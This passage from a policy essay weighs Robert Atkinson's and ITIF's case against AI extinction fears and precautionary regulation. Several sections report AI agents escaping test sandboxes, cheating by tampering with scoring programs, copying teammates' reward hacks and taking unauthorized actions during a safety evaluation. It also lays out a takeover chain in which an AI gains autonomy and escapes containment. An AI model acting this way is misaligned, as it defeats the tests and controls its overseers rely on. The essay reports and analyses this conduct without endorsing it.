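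Atkinson joked that we will be lucky if machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich. This prediction has held up better. In *The Robotics Bottleneck*, Pethokoukis (2026) thought it plausible that humanoid robots are still very early in their deployment. Brooks told The New York Times that general-purpose humanoids will not enter homes soon and are not safe enough to be around people. A robot cook is therefore still some way off, though the obstacle now is dexterity more than intelligence.

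Robots do matter to the extinction argument. An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and chip factories, so until robots can do that work, an AI that plans ahead has a reason to keep people alive. This is a better argument than the joke, but it doesn't apply to a reckless AI, and it stops applying once robots can do the work. An AI could also do great harm through computers, without robots.

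### Would anyone build an unsafe machine?

Atkinson's last reason matters most if the other three fail. Even if people could build machines with human-level intelligence, he wrote, the machines would stay under human control, because nobody would build them unless they were "largely safe" and their benefits outweighed their costs. Other technologies face the same market pressure. A company that sells a dangerous product loses customers and faces lawsuits, so it has good reason to test the product before selling it.

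AI developers do test their models, and some of the results have improved. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5.2 was less likely in controlled tests to break out of its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Anthropic also sells the model to the general public only with added safeguards, under the name Fable, and limits Mythos to organizations it has approved. Governments can intervene too. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models.

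But the market has not imposed a common standard. Gray Swan, a security company, counts how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are averages over 25 scenarios:

| Released model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
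| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst rate is nearly eighty times the best, and Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Atkinson could reply that the low rates prove the problem can be solved, and that cheating on office chores is tolerable in a cheap product. But in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported the worry that the same habits will matter more when the stakes are higher. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation.

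Tests of a single model before release can also miss problems, because a model that behaves well alone may behave badly alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, and 34 percent cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

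Competition discourages caution. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Gray Swan dated its reports on five new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to the next nine days. A company that held a model back for an extra month of testing would fall behind several rivals. Companies also have the weakest incentives to prevent the worst outcomes. A company can't lose more than it owns, however many people a disaster harms, and after an extinction there would be no customers to leave it and no courts to sue it in. The market made tractors safer partly because people survived the accidents and learned from them, which no one could do after an extinction.

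Atkinson's argument therefore depends on safety research, because a company can refuse to sell an unsafe machine only if it can tell that the machine is unsafe. In the 2016 report, he asked policymakers to "significantly increase support" for work on AI, including work to make it safer, more secure and more transparent. Russell and Tegmark had been asking for much of this in December.

Soares and Atkinson still disagreed about how much effort should go into making AI more capable and how much into controlling it. On the 2015 panel, Soares complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, while researchers spent very little time on getting them to follow human goals. Atkinson, by contrast, warned in the Luddite Award report, which Gizmodo Australia quoted, that alarm could dry up funding for everything except "how to control, rather than enable AI."

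## Why does he oppose precautionary AI policy?

Atkinson opposes precautionary policies such as holding back the most powerful AI systems until their developers can show that they are safe. A government might want such a policy as insurance even if it considers extinction unlikely. He thinks that people habitually overrate the dangers of new technology, that delay deprives them of growth and better health, and that China gains when America hesitates.

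### Precaution and innovation as rules

Under the precautionary principle, governments restrict a technology that may cause serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The weak form means only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments adopted the Rio Declaration, which calls for "cost-effective" measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, so they still have to consider what the measures cost. The strong form puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not release a technology until they have shown it is safe.

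Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, worrying laboratory results could justify compulsory tests for new AI models. The strong form would keep a model off the market until its developer had ruled out disaster, which may be impossible for a very capable system. The strong form can also contradict itself, because restrictions can do serious harm too. A ban on a new vaccine prevents side effects but lets the disease spread, so a strict reading would forbid both the vaccine and the ban.

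Atkinson's alternative to precaution is the innovation principle. In his 2016 report on AI myths, he wrote that society should assume AI will be "fundamentally good" and address risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology." He added that AI will make some mistakes and prevent others, loosely using the statistical terms Type I and Type II errors, which mean false alarms and misses.

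Suppose doctors miss 10 tumors in every 1,000 scans, while a program misses 6, including 2 that doctors would have caught. A regulator who looked only at those 2 would ban the program, and doctors would go back to missing 6 tumors that it would have found. Patients saved by the program may never know that it saved them, so the regulator will hear mostly from patients whose tumors it missed.

The idea of learning from mistakes has a longer history. A post on the blog Technology Liberation Front gives the most prominence to *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error against what he called "trial without error." He argued that people become healthier and richer only if they accept uncertainty and some failures.

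### Fear of new technology

Atkinson calls public fear that goes beyond the evidence "techno-panic". He and David Moschella, a technology researcher, made the general case against such fear in *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (May 2024). According to ITIF's *New Book Debunks 40 Myths About Privacy, Jobs, AI* (2024), they conclude that technology's effect on society is overwhelmingly positive and want to restore the West's faith in progress. The Bill Walton Show's *Is Technology a Force for Good or Evil?* lists charges against technology that they reject, including lost privacy, lost jobs, harm to children and a threat to the human race.

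ITIF thinks these fears follow a cycle, peaking and then fading as people get used to the technology. Atkinson made this point in his 2018 testimony in California, warning of a "rising techno-panic" over AI and quoting ITIF's 2015 report on privacy panics. His 8 October 2026 essay, "Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains," argues, according to ITIF's summary, that such panics arise because the brain reacts to uncertainty with fear before reason catches up, and that giving in to them is bad for humanity.

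He may well be right about the brain, but the origin of a fear doesn't tell us whether it is justified. People seem to learn to fear snakes very easily, and some snakes are venomous. Atkinson's own essays warn that America faces "catastrophic defeat" by China. That warning also plays on fear of an uncertain future, but it would be silly to dismiss the essays for that reason. A quick reflex is also a poor explanation for the views of researchers who have studied the problem for years, although people who worry about AI are probably more likely to take up that research.

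The record of failed alarms is better evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that were supposed to end civilization and haven't. This record is a good reason to give little weight to alarm alone and to ask for a specific argument. Palladium accepts that readers should judge each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend.

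Because it is a list of panics, the record also leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos. People prevented some disasters by acting on the warnings, as when governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. And no list of extinction warnings could include one that came true, because nobody would survive to record it.

Humanity's survival of past extinction alarms proves less than it seems to. If people had raised 20 independent alarms, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, humanity would still have had a 36 percent chance of surviving all of them.

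*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, an article in Perspectives on Psychological Science, supports Atkinson's claim that technology panics recur. It traces similar worries about novels, radio and smartphones, but also finds that research routinely fails to resolve them. If so, a panic may fade because the public has moved on to a newer technology, even if no one has shown that the old fear was wrong.

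### The price of delay

Atkinson accepts that technology has drawbacks. In ITIF's *New Report Argues ‘Techlash’ Could Undermine Economic Growth, Slow Progress* (2019), he said the question was whether society could manage them sensibly and whether the benefits outweighed them, and answered "unquestionably, yes" to both. In his 2016 report, he wrote that developing AI more slowly would mean lower growth in income per person and slower progress in health care and on the environment. In a piece for American Compass, a conservative think tank, he argued that exaggerated talk of technological revolution leads policymakers to bans, heavy regulation and taxes, and that average workers would suffer most from the resulting slowdown.

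He weighed AI's risks and benefits the same way in a debate held by the Washington Union Society and the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute on 3 October 2026. He opposed the motion that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but someone could vote with him and still want strict safety rules. The motion is about all of AI's risks and benefits, while the case for a particular rule depends on how much risk it removes and how much benefit it gives up.

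A made-up example can show how much risk the benefits might justify. Suppose average income starts at $50,000. After 20 years it reaches about $74,300 if it grows by 2 percent a year, and about $81,900, or roughly 10 percent more, if faster AI raises growth to 2.5 percent.

If the faster path also carries an added chance, *p*, of losing everything, expected income in year 20 is (1 − *p*) × $81,900. This equals $74,300 when *p* is about 9 percent, so a person who cared only about expected income that year should accept any smaller risk.

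Few people would take that bet with their lives. American agencies that write safety rules typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, an extra $7,600 a year for 30 years, about $230,000 in total, would justify only about a 2 percent risk of death.

Counting later generations can lower the break-even risk further, but only under certain assumptions. If the faster path left everyone 10 percent richer forever, adding up future income would still give 9 percent, because both the gain and the loss would last. But the slower economy may reach the same income later. At 2 percent growth, it reaches $81,900 about five years after the faster one. If incomes eventually level off, and humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, the faster path adds roughly five good years out of 1,000, which an added risk of 0.5 percent would cancel.

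| What the illustration counts | Added extinction risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| Average income in year 20 | about 9% |
| 30 years of extra income, against one's own life | about 2% |
| 1,000 years of human life, with the slower path five years behind | about 0.5% |

Atkinson's point about health is a reason against delaying AI. If a five-year delay in medical progress caused 5 million deaths a year, 25 million people would die, or about 0.3 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, avoiding those deaths would justify accepting another 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk. Such a delay would be a terrible loss, and advocates of a pause need to include it in their calculations.

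The benefits of avoiding delay can therefore justify faster development if it adds a few hundredths of a percent to the risk of extinction. If it adds several percent, the benefits would have to be far larger than in this example.

### Harms that leave no second try

Fixing problems as they arise works well when people can recover from them. If a bank's software wrongly turns down loans, the bank can correct it and compensate the customers. Critics of Atkinson's rule argue that extinction can't be repaired, so at least some protection has to be in place beforehand. David Robinson, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in The Atlantic that AI needs safety layers like those of nuclear plants, according to Digital Journal's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026). A nuclear plant has several barriers to keep one failure from becoming a disaster, and it can still produce electricity.

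Nuclear power also illustrates Atkinson's fear about precaution. Countries that closed reactors or stopped building them often burned more coal instead, and pollution from coal kills people every year.

His side also argues that extinction is so bad that even a tiny, speculative probability of it could be used to block any technology. If someone claims that a physics experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, the expected toll among 8 billion people is eight deaths, and many more if we count future generations. By this reasoning, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster that nobody can completely rule out. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy, and questions whether governments should halt progress over risks that nobody can quantify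 accurately. It also concedes that humanity's record of zero extinctions is only mild comfort.

This objection works against people who rely on tiny probabilities, but many people who fear AI think the probability is large. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the developers of advanced AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

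Castro, Atkinson's successor at ITIF, replied on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He argued that the 10 percent estimate has no empirical basis, since no AI has ever pursued humanity's extinction on its own and there is no record from which to calculate how often that happens. He is right that Hubinger's number is a judgment, not a measurement. But the same lack of data makes it hard to defend a number below 0.5 percent, so legislators who decline to act are also relying on somebody's judgment.

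Castro then broke the scenario into steps. An AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with people's, gain enough autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome any remaining obstacles. He accepted that researchers have demonstrated some of these steps in controlled settings, but saw little evidence that the full sequence would happen in the real world.

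A scenario that requires many steps is often unlikely, but how unlikely depends on the probability of each step. If each of the five steps had a 20 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.03 percent. At 50 percent each it would be 3 percent, and at 80 percent it would be 33 percent. The steps are also connected, since a vastly more capable AI would probably be better at avoiding detection and getting around obstacles.

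Castro mentioned two catastrophes that never came: "grey goo," a swarm of self-copying nanomachines that consumes the world, and a black hole created by the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists answered the second fear by pointing out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's beams have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has an equally good answer to fears about superintelligence, because it has no natural precedent.

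The case for a slowdown also depends on how much of the danger it would remove. If Hubinger's 10 percent estimate were right and a pause cut the risk by a tenth, the risk would fall by one percentage point. That would justify the pause on the longest view in the table but not on the other two. A pause that only delayed the same dangerous machine would do much less good, unless researchers used the time to make it safer.

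Atkinson's rule and his critics' might be compatible if AI's problems first appear on a small scale. When agents get around restrictions in a laboratory, the risk has already arisen, so even the innovation principle would allow governments to act on it. The two sides disagree most about an AI that behaves well in every test and fails only once it is powerful enough to make the failure irreversible.

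### The China argument

Atkinson's third argument comes from his recent work on China. In January, Atkinson (2026) argued in *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War* that America can no longer win this war with China, which is too big and progressing too fast, but must avoid losing it. In September he called the American regulatory state a major headwind for strategic industries. On 15 October he wrote that conflicting rulebooks and resistance to new technology were helping China win, and in November that the West must embrace technological progress again or decline.

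Most of this concerns manufacturing and trade, and AI is only one industry among many. On 22 October he pointed out that AI investment was booming while manufacturing output was stagnant. If he is right, AI is the industry where America needs the least help, and a modest safety rule for the largest models would have little effect on the wider contest. Conflicting state rules that keep hospitals and factories from using AI would matter more to him.

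The China argument is stronger against a pause that only America observes. If China carried on, the delay would set Americans back without removing most of the danger. But that is a better reason to seek an agreement that includes China than to hurry toward a machine nobody can control. The country that builds superintelligence first may gain great power if the technology is controllable, but otherwise it is in as much danger as the country that loses the race. The China argument therefore can't replace an argument that the risk is small.

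Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) questions whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. American companies lead in building larger models and agents, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots, and is trying to make its own chips. This weakens the idea that any American delay would let China win. But Atkinson could reply that robots are what a manufacturing power needs.

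Technology companies also have an interest in this claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they began using it to head off regulation, citing Mark Zuckerberg, who told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind. Their motive is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, just as the origin of a fear doesn't show that the fear is unfounded.

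### What ITIF wants instead

ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023) recommended a halt to new laws aimed directly at generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) until the panic cycle reached its final stage. Castro urged policymakers to "remain calm." This is sensible advice if the fear is baseless. But if the danger is real and growing, people may never calm down, and lawmakers who followed the advice would never pass such a law.

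By September 2026, Castro faced much stronger proposals than the ones ITIF had criticized in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Amodei wanted companies to "pace the frontier," and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported slowing down. Castro thought their expertise was worth considering but noted that several of them had given similar warnings for years.

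He proposed that governments and companies test models for dangerous capabilities, improve containment, monitor systems, and study how models work internally and how to align them. He also wanted a national effort to use AI for cyber defense, because the leading models had shown they could find and exploit weaknesses in existing software.

Castro also argued that progress could make AI safer, since more capable models might follow constraints more reliably and help researchers find flaws. That is plausible, but researchers can use today's models to study safety while developers wait to build the next ones, and a more capable model is a better safety tool only if researchers can trust its work.

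In November, he used the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* to set out an agenda he hoped moderate Democrats and Republicans would support. It would increase federal funding for AI safety research and support the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also set environmental standards for data centers, have their operators pay a fair share of electricity costs, and speed up the adoption of AI in health care, education and transportation. He warned against a rival agenda of development pauses, moratoriums on data centers and expansive regulation, though he said some of its proposals might address legitimate concerns.

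Michael Lind, who wrote *Big Is Beautiful* with Atkinson, reached a similar position by a different argument. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with the threats from AI. He thinks there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with separate uses in medicine, commerce, defense and other fields. He cited Donald Trump and Lina Khan in support, although the Khan post he quoted also called for new efforts alongside the enforcement of existing laws.

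Regulating AI by field makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can judge better than a general AI agency. It works less well when hospitals, banks and armies all use the same model, because a flaw affects all of them at once and no single regulator is responsible for it.

Castro's testing agenda could catch such a flaw before release, but a test protects people only if someone is required to act on a bad result. Holding back one model that failed would fit an evidence-based approach far better than pausing the whole industry. It would still slow a technology before it had done any harm, which Atkinson's innovation principle was meant to prevent.
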